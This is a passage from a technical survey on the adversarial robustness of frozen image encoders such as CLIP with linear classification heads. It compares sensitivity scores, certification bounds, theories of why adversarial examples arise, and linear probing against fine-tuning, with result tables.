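Because ‖W‖ multiplies the sensitivity score in the loss bound, Nern and colleagues argue for penalising large weights when training the head. With this penalty, the largest row norm of the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 encoder fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the loss rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. For Fashion-MNIST on the ImageNet encoder, the norm fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and the loss rise from 9.4 to 7.3. For Intel Image on the same encoder, the loss rise was already low and stayed at 0.14.

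The smaller rise in loss is weak evidence that the penalty makes a classifier harder to fool. Halving every weight would usually shrink the rise too, without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images. The flip condition stays the same because the gap and the weight difference shrink together. A penalty can also change the direction of the weight vectors, which could widen the margins. The paper reports losses for the penalised heads but not robust accuracies, so its results don't show whether the penalty widened the margins or only shrank the scores.

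The frozen features limit how wide the margins can get. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proves an upper limit on the average distance between the inputs and a linear classifier's boundary, set by the distance between the two class means. The result applies to a linear head if one treats the features as its inputs. Take two equally common classes and a head that makes no errors, and let v be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Averaging the margins over both classes gives

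$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the classes. If these lie 1 apart, no way of training the head can raise the average margin above 0.5.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this distance. The same paper constructs images of vertical and horizontal lines, with a very slight difference in background brightness between the two classes. A linear classifier can separate them perfectly by adding up the pixel values, yet an arbitrarily small change in brightness can fool it. A linear head on frozen features could rely on a similarly small difference.

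### Unfamiliar images raise the score

The largest scores in the table come from a mismatch between the encoder's training images and the new task. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-100 encoder scored 1.0 on its own data and between 0.98 and 2.11 on the three new tasks. An encoder that resists attack on the images it learned from may resist it poorly on others, and accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal this. The head on the ImageNet encoder classified 87% of clean Fashion-MNIST pictures correctly but none under attack.

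Part of the effect comes from enlarging small pictures. The ImageNet encoder received CIFAR-10 images stretched from 32 to 256 pixels a side, which gives the attacker 64 times as many values to change. Nern and colleagues repeated the test at smaller sizes:

| CIFAR-10 image size | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| 128×128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
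| 64×64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

Image size can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet pictures at 256 pixels scored only 1.27. The experiment also shows that the flip condition can miss nearly all the images that survive the attack. At 128 pixels, 57% of the images survived, but only 0.2% met the condition.

To vary the mismatch more gradually, the researchers added noise or blur to CIFAR-100 and retrained the head on the degraded images. At the highest severity, clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to just under 64% in both cases. The sensitivity score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 with noise and to 1.20 with blur, while robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 40.9% with noise and to 35.5% with blur. The score reflected a difference in robustness between noise and blur that clean accuracy did not.

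Someone choosing a frozen encoder should therefore measure the score on images from the intended task rather than rely on the ImageNet score. If they later fine-tune the encoder, g changes and the earlier measurement no longer predicts the head's robustness.

### Displacement measured on CLIP

Scores in exactly this form are hard to find for CLIP, but Schlarmann and colleagues report a closely related measure. They ran a 100-step attack at 4/255 on 500 ImageNet images and found that it moved CLIP ViT-L/14's unnormalised features by an average squared distance of 903.8. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so the sensitivity score measured by this attack would be at most about 30. For the most stable encoder they retrained, the average squared distance between its features under attack and the original CLIP's clean features was 81.9.

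A displacement of 30 means little unless we know how long the vectors are. The same paper proves that changing the encoder can change an image's cosine with any text by at most twice the displacement divided by the length of the longer of the two image vectors. The proof also works when the image changes instead of the encoder. A given displacement therefore matters less to a zero-shot head when the features are long.

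Xia and colleagues attacked the CLIP encoders inside the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with a budget of 16/255. In their captioning tests, the average cosine between clean and attacked features ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the model and the attack. These cosines correspond to angles of 64 to 70 degrees, whereas the 99%-confident prediction above is certain to withstand only 4 degrees. The budget was large by the standards of CLIP research, but the attacks steered the features towards a chosen target instead of as far as possible, so larger displacements may exist.

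### From a measured displacement to a guarantee

A stronger attack might find a larger displacement, so a measured sensitivity score is a lower bound on the true score, and the measured shares of images meeting the flip condition are upper bounds on the true shares. Certifying robustness requires a proven upper bound on the displacement.

Yang and colleagues obtain one from the encoder's Jacobian J. Extending a 2017 result by Hein and Andriushchenko, they show that the smallest Euclidean change to an image that could turn class y into class j has length at least

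$$\frac{m_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\max_{x'}\|J(x')\|_2}$$

where the maximum covers all images x′ within a chosen distance of x, and the result holds for changes up to that distance. The first factor is the normalised margin from the flip condition, and the second depends only on the encoder. Because the bound assumes the encoder's steepest response all the way along the path, it can't be tighter than a flip condition that uses the true worst displacement.

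Certification also requires an extremely flat encoder. A budget of 1/255 allows a Euclidean change of about 1.5 in the image, so certifying a margin of 0.5 would require the encoder's Jacobian norm to stay below about 0.33 everywhere near that image. *LipSim* (2023) certifies an image-similarity measure using an encoder whose features never move further than the image does. Even with such an encoder, a budget of 1/255 could move the features by as much as 1.5.

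CLIP has no known ceiling of this kind. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that an ordinarily trained network has some ceiling on how strongly it magnifies changes, but its value is unknown. Multiplying the ceilings for the separate layers usually gives a number too high to be useful. For example, if each of 24 layers could double a change, the product would be almost 17 million. The self-attention layers in vision transformers are especially hard to bound. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a better ceiling on how strongly one such layer responds near a given input, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists constraining the whole architecture as an open problem.

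*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) determines exactly where a zero-shot prediction changes as the feature vector moves along a path that represents a change in meaning. This analysis covers the head but not the encoder, so it doesn't bound how far a pixel change can move the features.

Xia and colleagues get a guarantee by changing the classifier to use CLIP features averaged over many copies of the image with random noise added. Similar images produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages can differ only by a small amount, which depends on the size of the noise. For the frozen ViT-L/14 encoder alone, they could certify a cosine above 0.5 for 41.0% of images against changes of Euclidean length 0.125, and for 0.1% at length 0.25. With a trained denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, the shares rose to 99.0%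 and 63.0%.

They then trained a head on these features for 50 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy was 79.0% at length 0.25 and 50.0% at length 1.0. The average certified length was 0.82, equivalent to changing every value of a 224×224 image by about half a colour step, so the guarantee usually doesn't cover even the smallest attack budget in common use. On a zero-shot task, matching photographs to captions, the method certified only 4.4% of CLIP's top matches at length 0.25 with the same amount of noise. Many captions are nearly interchangeable, so the margins are very narrow.

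Features can move far without changing the trained head's decision. When an attack of Euclidean length 8 pushed the smoothed features away from their clean values, only 5.4% of images kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 to those values, but the head still classified 86.6% correctly. The attack was designed to move the features, not to cause misclassification, so an attack aimed at the head's decision boundaries could lower accuracy further.

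## Why small changes to an image move CLIP's features so far

Researchers have not settled on an explanation for adversarial examples, in CLIP or in any other network. For a linear head on frozen features, a theory may address either how far a small pixel change moves the feature vector or how far the vector has to move before the prediction flips. Some theories that seem to compete address different parts of this problem, and most of the evidence comes from encoders other than CLIP.

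### Contrastive training and crowded classes

CLIP's loss pushes an image away from every caption in the batch except its own. The batches are so large that one with a photo of a dog will usually include other captions about dogs, and the loss pushes the photo away from those too. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that such false negatives make an encoder easier to attack. Their encoders learned from images alone, so the matching pair is two altered copies of one picture, and the loss pushes that picture away from all the others in the batch.

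The argument is that the loss also separates pictures of the same class, which spreads the feature vectors evenly over the unit sphere. Each class then covers a wide area and lies close to its neighbours, so many pictures sit near a boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to alter the prediction.

Wang and Isola had already proved a version of the first step in 2020. They showed that, as the batch grows without limit, minimising the contrastive loss amounts to keeping matching pairs close and spreading everything else evenly. The last step rests on the intuition that moving features farther takes a larger change in pixels, which may not hold if one encoder's features move more easily than another's.

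To test the argument, Gupta and colleagues trained contrastive encoders on CIFAR-10 with and without labels. With labels, the loss pushed apart only pictures of different classes. The average distance between pictures of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class, compared with 1.19 times without labels. A ratio of 1 would mean no separation. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, robust accuracy was 24.3% with labels, 13.7% without, and 18.6% for an ordinary supervised network trained with cross-entropy. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) made a similar comparison using 20-step PGD and also found that contrastive training without labels was the least robust.

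Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. Filtering out likely false negatives during training closed up to 68% of the robustness gap with supervised training.

### Encoders that don't fit the pattern

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one and reaches a different conclusion. On average across 34 attacks on ImageNet, five of the seven lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised encoder did (46–53% against 55%). DINO lost about the same share and SwAV slightly more.

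This average mixes attacks of very different strengths. Changing a single pixel hardly affected any of the eight encoders, while one of the strongest attacks reduced all of them to zero. The results for 20 steps of PGD are easier to interpret. The budgets appear to be 0.25/255 and 1/255, because the single-step results at the smaller budget closely match those of Gupta and colleagues.

| Encoder | Does training push individual images apart? | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
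|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | Yes | 74.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 68.9% | 26.6% | 0.3% |
| VICReg | No | 71.3% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Barlow Twins | No | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| BYOL | No | 74.6% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| DINO | No | 75.3% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | No, but it spreads them evenly over clusters | 75.3% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | No, it uses labels | 76.1% | 35.3% | 0.4% |

Something other than false negatives must matter. SimCLR and MoCoV3 use the same kind of contrastive loss, yet MoCoV3 keeps far more accuracy at the smaller attack budget, and DINO does worst even though it has no false negatives. One candidate is the extra layers that sit between the encoder and the loss during training. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 71% to 52% to 46% across successive versions of MoCo, and the paper attributes much of this improvement to those layers.

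The two studies differ less in their measurements than in how they interpret them. Gupta and colleagues also found SimCLR and SwAV less robust than the supervised ResNet-50, and BYOL more robust. The later paper does challenge the last step of their argument, as it found no meaningful correlation between robustness and the distances within and between classes in the encoders' CIFAR-10 features. But with only eight encoders, a moderate correlation would be easy to miss. Also, in linear probes on CIFAR under a single-step attack, the supervised encoder lost the least accuracy.

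At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy is close to zero for all eight encoders. Among the ResNet-50s, some training methods produce encoders that fail at slightly smaller perturbations than others, but training with labels doesn't prevent the failure.

For vision transformers, training seems to matter more. Gupta and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 models with PGD at 1/255 and found that accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 27.5% with supervised training, 14.1% with DINO and 2.4% with MoCoV3. CLIP's ViT-B/16 with a zero-shot head had 1.0% accuracy at the same budget, averaged over 16 other datasets. This is suggestive, but the researchers used ready-made models, which may differ in more than their training objective.

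Neither study tested CLIP, whose features don't have the shape that the argument assumes. According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), the image vectors and the text vectors form two separate ellipsoids, both shifted away from the origin. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, each group therefore occupies a narrow cone instead of the whole sphere. Classes can also be crowded inside a cone, so the argument's conclusion could still hold for CLIP.

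The separation between the two cones also affects stability. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek, 2026) found that moving one group of embeddings towards the mean of the other makes predictions less likely to change when the embeddings are perturbed, without reducing clean accuracy. This result concerns how far embeddings can move before the head's prediction changes, and it may not carry over to pixel attacks. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

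Crowded classes can't explain why the features move. Ghofrani and colleagues compared the internal features of clean and attacked images and found large differences in all the normally trained networks they tested. These included networks trained with and without labels, and with and without a contrastive loss.

### Matching images in almost every direction

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) starts from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a concept. People would accept only a tiny part of image space as pictures of a bedroom. If the network's set for "bedroom" extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

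The researchers measured this set for CLIP by choosing a prompt, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and counting an image as a match if its cosine with the text vector was at least 0.6. Real photos typically reach only about 0.3 with a short matching prompt, and random static reaches about 0.25. They started from static, followed the gradient until the cosine passed 0.6, and repeated this to collect many matches.

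They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions a collection of points varies:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the j-th principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

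For CLIP ViT-B/32, whose input has 150,528 values, the ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kinds of scene. Replacing the prompt with random letters gave a ratio statistically indistinguishable from those for real concepts, and all the matching images looked like static. The size of the set of matching images therefore seems to depend little on the prompt's meaning.

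A high participation ratio doesn't prove that the set fills image space. The starting points already vary in every direction, so images that end up close to them will have a high ratio too. The high ratio therefore largely reflects the fact that every patch of static has a match nearby, which is close to restating the vulnerability the ratio is meant to explain. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 3,450 dimensions for CLIP and about 45 for photographs. CLIP's figure is still much larger, but this lower bound is only 2% of the available dimensions.

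Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the network's set with a randomly placed ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of image space, and calculate how far away a random image is:

$$\text{average squared distance} \;\approx\; \left(\sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2 + \frac{D-d}{6}$$

R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes, and the first term counts as zero if R is larger than $\sqrt{d/6}$. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid can't extend towards the image in the D − d missing directions, so each of them adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average. In simulations with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

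In this model, raising the dimension shrinks the distance only if the ellipsoid is also large. With R = 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468 even for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. A squared distance of 50 is still a length of about 7, four times the length that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The model therefore reproduces a trend but doesn't explain why real attacks succeed at such small budgets.

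The test on real networks covered 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most from RobustBench and none of them CLIP. Here an image counted as a match if the network gave the class a probability above 90%. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a network with no robust accuracy and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for natural images. As robustness increased, the squared distance from static to the nearest match found rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. ImageNet classifiers showed similar trends.

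These results are only correlational, since adversarial training could shrink the set and raise robust accuracy without the smaller set causing the higher accuracy. The fixed 90% confidence threshold is another problem. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even when they are right, so reaching 90% is harder for them whatever the shape of the set.

One network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43.2% and participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become fairly robust while the ratio for some classes stays near its maximum of 3,072. Low dimension may still be necessary for complete robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues believe, but testing that would take an experiment that changes the dimension directly.

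### Patterns that people do not see

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from the data. Images contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, networks learn them because they help, and an attacker can rewrite them without any visible change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, set out the theory's definitions before disputing it. Let f be a number computed from the image, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature f is useful if

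$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

for some positive ρ, and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition and fails the second.

The main evidence was a set of artificial training images. For each real image, an optimiser adjusted a second image until an ordinary network gave both the same feature vector. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but a classifier trained only on them does well on real photographs.

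Li and colleagues repeated the construction, then used several methods to train encoders with a linear head on the artificial images. They scored each method by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches on real images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, supervised training scored 0.645 and contrastive training only 0.074. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training scored 0.433. When the artificial images came from an adversarially trained network, and so kept patterns that people can recognise, contrastive training scored 0.775 and 0.791 on the two datasets.

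Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden patterns are shortcuts particular to one way of training, not real properties of the images. But all the patterns came from supervised networks. Contrastive encoders might rely on hidden patterns of their own, and so might CLIP, which learns from captions and wasn't tested. They also found that encoders trained on the recognisable images were mostly not robust under AutoAttack, so removing the hidden patterns from the data doesn't remove the vulnerability.

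There is a little direct evidence from CLIP. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP's gradients and feature shifts are concentrated in the middle and high frequencies of an image, which carry texture and fine detail. In a small 2024 experiment, researchers studied a fruit and vegetable classifier built on a frozen CLIP encoder. To follow what happens inside the encoder during an attack, they trained a separate linear probe at each layer to detect simple concepts such as "yellow" or "sphere".

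As the attack turned a lemon into a tomato, the last layer's probe for an oval shape became less active and its probe for a sphere became active. The sphere probes at the first layer and halfway through the network didn't change. When the attack turned a lemon into a banana, the probes for "yellow" stayed active. The attack therefore seems to replace the properties that differ between the two classes, keep those they share, and take effect late in the network.

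The researchers described these results as preliminary. They showed only a few examples and were not sure that the probes measured the concepts they were named after. The images covered only 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable, so a probe for "sphere" on a late layer may partly detect tomatoes. If it does, a change in its output only reflects the change in the prediction.

A newer theory starts from how networks store what they detect. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that networks represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of concept i and $v_i$ its direction (of length one), reading concept j from the vector h gives

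$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Other concepts each contribute weakly to a class's score, and the sum of these contributions is interference. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few concepts are present at once, but an attacker can combine many weak contributions that all favour the wrong class.

In small artificial networks, the attacks that PGD found had a cosine of 0.92–0.97 with the best attack that the theory predicts. This close agreement is expected, because in a linear network the predicted attack is essentially the gradient, which PGD follows. The share of attacks that also fooled a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' concept directions became more alike, which is a more informative result. Small vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer also showed the expected structure.

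Stevinson and colleagues claim that overlap between feature directions is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. They didn't test CLIP. A ten-class head on 768 features has ample room to keep its own directions apart, so most of the interference would have to arise inside the encoder. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that interference does arise there and that it compounds from layer to layer.

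### Whether more or better data helps

Training on 400 million images didn't make CLIP robust, but a larger or cleaner collection might. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often altering a correctly classified image made a model misclassify it. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower.

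However, larger datasets are usually used to train larger models. When the researchers fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only about 0.5 points, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights accounted for about 12.5.

Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million curated images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. Most CLIP models, tested with zero-shot heads, were less robust than the size of their datasets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of image–text pairs from the web is the cause. The zero-shot heads may also be partly responsible, since many of the other models had classifiers trained on ImageNet, the dataset used for the test.

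We can infer little from these results about the attacks discussed so far, because the alterations were all plainly visible and none was computed from a gradient. They included coloured masks, shifted hues, blur and artistic renderings. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" to gradient attacks on its features. Greater model size did not help CLIP either, since its ViT-L/14 withstood PGD no better than the smaller ViT-B/32 did.

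More data does help when training includes attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. To test whether more data also helps in ordinary pre-training, one could run a gradient attack on CLIP encoders that differ only in their training data. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks among their next steps.

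## Frozen encoder with a linear head compared with a fully trained network

A linear head on a frozen encoder can be easier or harder to attack than a fully fine-tuned network, depending on whether the encoder was already robust and whether the new training includes adversarial examples. Published results that seem to conflict often differ in one of these conditions.

Fine-tuning an ordinary encoder without adversarial training makes it slightly more robust than freezing it and training a linear head, but this advantage probably disappears at the usual attack budgets. Adversarial training widens the gap because it can make a whole network fairly robust but does almost nothing for a head on an ordinary frozen encoder. Freezing an encoder that is already robust can preserve robustness that fine-tuning would destroy, if the encoder's features suit the new task.

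### Ordinary training from an ordinary encoder

The broadest comparison comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, which also tested its eight ResNet-50 encoders on nine smaller datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. None of the encoders is CLIP's. The researchers adapted each encoder to each dataset by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, then ran 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal perturbations, which each apply one fixed pattern to all images.

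| Average over eight encoders and nine datasets | Linear head, frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.4% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy under per-image attacks | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Share of accuracy lost to per-image attacks | 60% | 49% |
| Share of accuracy lost to universal perturbations | 49% | 43% |

The benefit of fine-tuning varied by dataset. The frozen features worked worst on aircraft, with a clean accuracy of 54%, and fine-tuning on that dataset reduced the accuracy loss under per-image attacks from 73% to 54%. On pets, where linear heads were already 89% accurate, the loss was about 52% with or without fine-tuning.

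Fine-tuning also made it harder to judge in advance which encoder to choose. For per-image attacks, the correlation between an encoder's loss on ImageNet and its average loss on the new datasets was 0.88 with linear heads but 0.36 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. The researchers infer that fine-tuning changes the weaknesses that per-image attacks exploit but not those that universal perturbations exploit. However, with only eight encoders, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.85.

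On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning changed the encoders' ranking under a weak one-step attack. With a linear head on the frozen encoder, SwAV had the lowest accuracy of the eight encoders (19.4%), but after fine-tuning it had the highest (79.9%). The supervised encoder went from first (42.8%) to last (62.3%), although its accuracy under attack also rose.

Fine-tuning does not help on every kind of task. On Pascal VOC, a benchmark for outlining objects, frozen encoders lost 73–78% of their score under attack and fine-tuned ones lost 76–83%. The heads in that test were deep networks, so the result may not apply to linear heads.

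### Dividing the blame between head and encoder

The same researchers tried to work out which part of the classifier was responsible for its failures. Let z and z′ be the features of the clean and the attacked image, and s and s′ the corresponding class scores. The researchers computed two ratios:

$$D=\frac{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(s,s'))}{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(z,z'))}\qquad M=\frac{\text{mean}\,\|s-s'\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|z-z'\|_2}$$

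The ratio D compares how far the attack turns the score vector with how far it turns the feature vector, and the ratio M compares how far the two vectors move. Under a one-step attack, a regression on both ratios explained 56–85% of the variation in lost accuracy between encoders with linear heads, but 5–52% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with a linear head, SwAV had a D of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. After fine-tuning, SwAV still had a D of 1.7 but lost only 17%. The researchers tentatively conclude that unstable heads account for much of the vulnerability under linear probing.

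This evidence is weak because, with only eight encoders, two sets of random numbers in place of the two ratios would explain 29% of the variation on average. The paper is also inconsistent about what a high D means. It attributes a high D to the head in the discussion, but labels values above 1.5 as dominated by the encoder in the key to the results.

More basically, a high ratio can reflect an arbitrary choice in how the head represents its scores. Scaling W changes M, and adding the same vector to every row of W changes D, but neither operation affects the predictions.

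### Why the advantage shows only under weak attacks

As on ImageNet, the losses of 60% and 49% combine attacks that almost never work with others that almost always do. On CIFAR-10 with linear heads, twenty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 21–37% at the smaller budget (apparently 0.25/255) and to at most 0.03% at the larger (apparently 1/255). At the larger budget, PGD left at most 17% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, and at most 7% on the other eight datasets.

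An attack that almost never works can't distinguish two designs, and neither can one that almost always works. Any difference has to come from the attacks in between. The first-order approximation used earlier shows how this happens. If m(x) is the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, the prediction flips at a budget of roughly

$$\varepsilon^*(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |\partial m/\partial x_i|}$$

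Fine-tuning can raise this threshold by widening the gap or by making the gap less sensitive to the pixels. As an invented example, suppose it doubles the threshold for an image from 0.2/255 to 0.4/255. The fine-tuned network then still classifies the image correctly under an attack at 0.25/255 that fools the linear head, but both fail at 1/255.

Per-image results for the fine-tuned networks at 1/255 would show whether this happened, but the paper prints the same figures for every fine-tuned dataset it details, and they are identical to those for linear heads on aircraft. This looks like a copying error, so only the averages are usable.

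### CLIP-based and convolutional detectors on the same task

De Rosa and colleagues made a similar comparison with stronger attacks, on detectors of AI-generated images. They tested the two frozen CLIP detectors described earlier, two detectors built on the smaller CLIP ViT-B with every weight fine-tuned, and four fully fine-tuned convolutional networks. All eight were trained on the same dataset of real and generated images.

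The per-image attacks that fooled both frozen detectors on every image also fooled the other six on every image, even at the weaker setting. Universal perturbations succeeded more than 70% of the time. At this strength, an attacker who knew the detector did equally well against convolutional and CLIP encoders, and against frozen and fine-tuned ones.

Perturbations against convolutional detectors were strongest at medium and high frequencies and spread about equally in all directions, while those against CLIP detectors were concentrated at medium and low frequencies, with a cross-shaped spectrum. De Rosa and colleagues trace the cross to the first step of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches of 14 or 16 pixels a side. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP is most sensitive at medium and high frequencies, but they used a different task and measurement, so the two results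 don't necessarily conflict.

A test without attacks was consistent with the difference between the two families. When the researchers progressively blurred away high frequencies, a CLIP detector needed only the lowest part of the spectrum to reach its best performance, while a comparable convolutional detector needed a wider range to perform similarly.

Attacks transferred poorly between convolutional and CLIP detectors. De Rosa and colleagues report that fewer than 46% succeeded at the weaker setting and fewer than 64% at the stronger one, though a forger with many images to choose from could still get some through. Transferred attacks could make convolutional detectors classify fakes as real, which is usually what a forger wants. With CLIP detectors, they more easily caused real images to be classified as fake, and only when the changes were large.

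The type of encoder doesn't explain all of the transfer results. Attacks transferred easily among the three convolutional detectors that keep the image at full resolution in their first layer, even though one has a different architecture from the other two, but not easily from those three to the fourth, which shrinks the image in its first layer. Freezing probably doesn't explain the gap between the families, because all four CLIP detectors had similar spectra and two of them were fully fine-tuned.

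### Adversarial training from an ordinary encoder

Adversarial training can change this picture. For each training image, an attack first finds a harmful change δ, and the training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\ \theta,\hat\theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the frozen weights and $\hat\theta$ for the trainable weights, which are only the head's weights in linear probing and all of the network's weights in full fine-tuning.

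Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared these two extremes with four methods that train a small number of weights inside the encoder or attached to it. Adapters are small extra layers. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and prompt tuning gives each layer a few extra learned input vectors. Low-rank adaptation, known as LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

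$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Hua and colleagues used rank r = 16 and applied the correction to two matrices in each layer. For a 768×768 matrix, that means training 24,576 weights instead of 589,824.

The table gives their results for two ViT-B/16 encoders, one with ordinary ImageNet training and one from CLIP. The CLIP weights are not OpenAI's and were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Training used seven steps of PGD at 8/255, and testing used ten. Caltech-256 contains photographs of about 250 kinds of object. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

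| What training changes | CIFAR-10, from ImageNet | CIFAR-10, from CLIP | Caltech-256, from ImageNet | Caltech-256, from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 53.0% / 0.2% | 74.9% / 0.0% | 53.8% / 0.5% | 26.1% / 0.5% |
| Head and prompts | 68.6% / 31.4% | 40.4% / 24.9% | 36.9% / 9.9% | 7.7% / 4.9% |
| Head and biases | 56.3% / 31.2% | 55.9% / 32.1% | 41.1% / 16.1% | 8.6% / 5.0% |
| Head and LoRA | 82.4% / 47.7% | 69.4% / 41.0% | 1.0% / 1.1% | 4.9% / 4.9% |
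| Head and adapters | 64.2% / 29.1% | 58.7% / 28.5% | 46.2% / 10.9% | 8.0% / 6.6% |
| All weights | 87.9% / 50.5% | 78.5% / 45.3% | 52.8% / 25.9% | 37.2% / 5.3% |

Training only the head failed in every case, and the best robust accuracy with an ordinary encoder was 1.6%. That encoder was a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer that processes the image in small windows. The CLIP rows are among the few white-box results for a trained, many-class head on frozen CLIP features. The 0.0% on CIFAR-10 is conclusive for this head at 8/255, but the study doesn't report a figure for 1/255.

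### Why the head cannot repair the features

Training the head can't make the encoder less sensitive, and this limits what adversarial training can achieve. Call the set of feature vectors that the attacker can reach from an image x

$$R(x)=\{g(x+\delta):\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

For a given image, the set of feature vectors an attacker can produce depends only on the encoder and the perturbation budget. If the sets for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog share a vector, no head, linear or not, can classify both pictures correctly under attack, because it would have to give that vector two different labels.

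A linear head can fail under attack even when the sets of feature vectors reachable from two images don't overlap. The difference between its "cat" and "dog" scores is a linear function of the features, so if "cat" scores higher at two points, it scores higher everywhere on the line between them. A head that is right on every vector in R(x), the set reachable from image x, must therefore also be right on every weighted average of those vectors. If some weighted average of the vectors reachable from a cat picture equals one of those reachable from a dog picture, no linear head can classify both pictures correctly under attack, though a more flexible head might.

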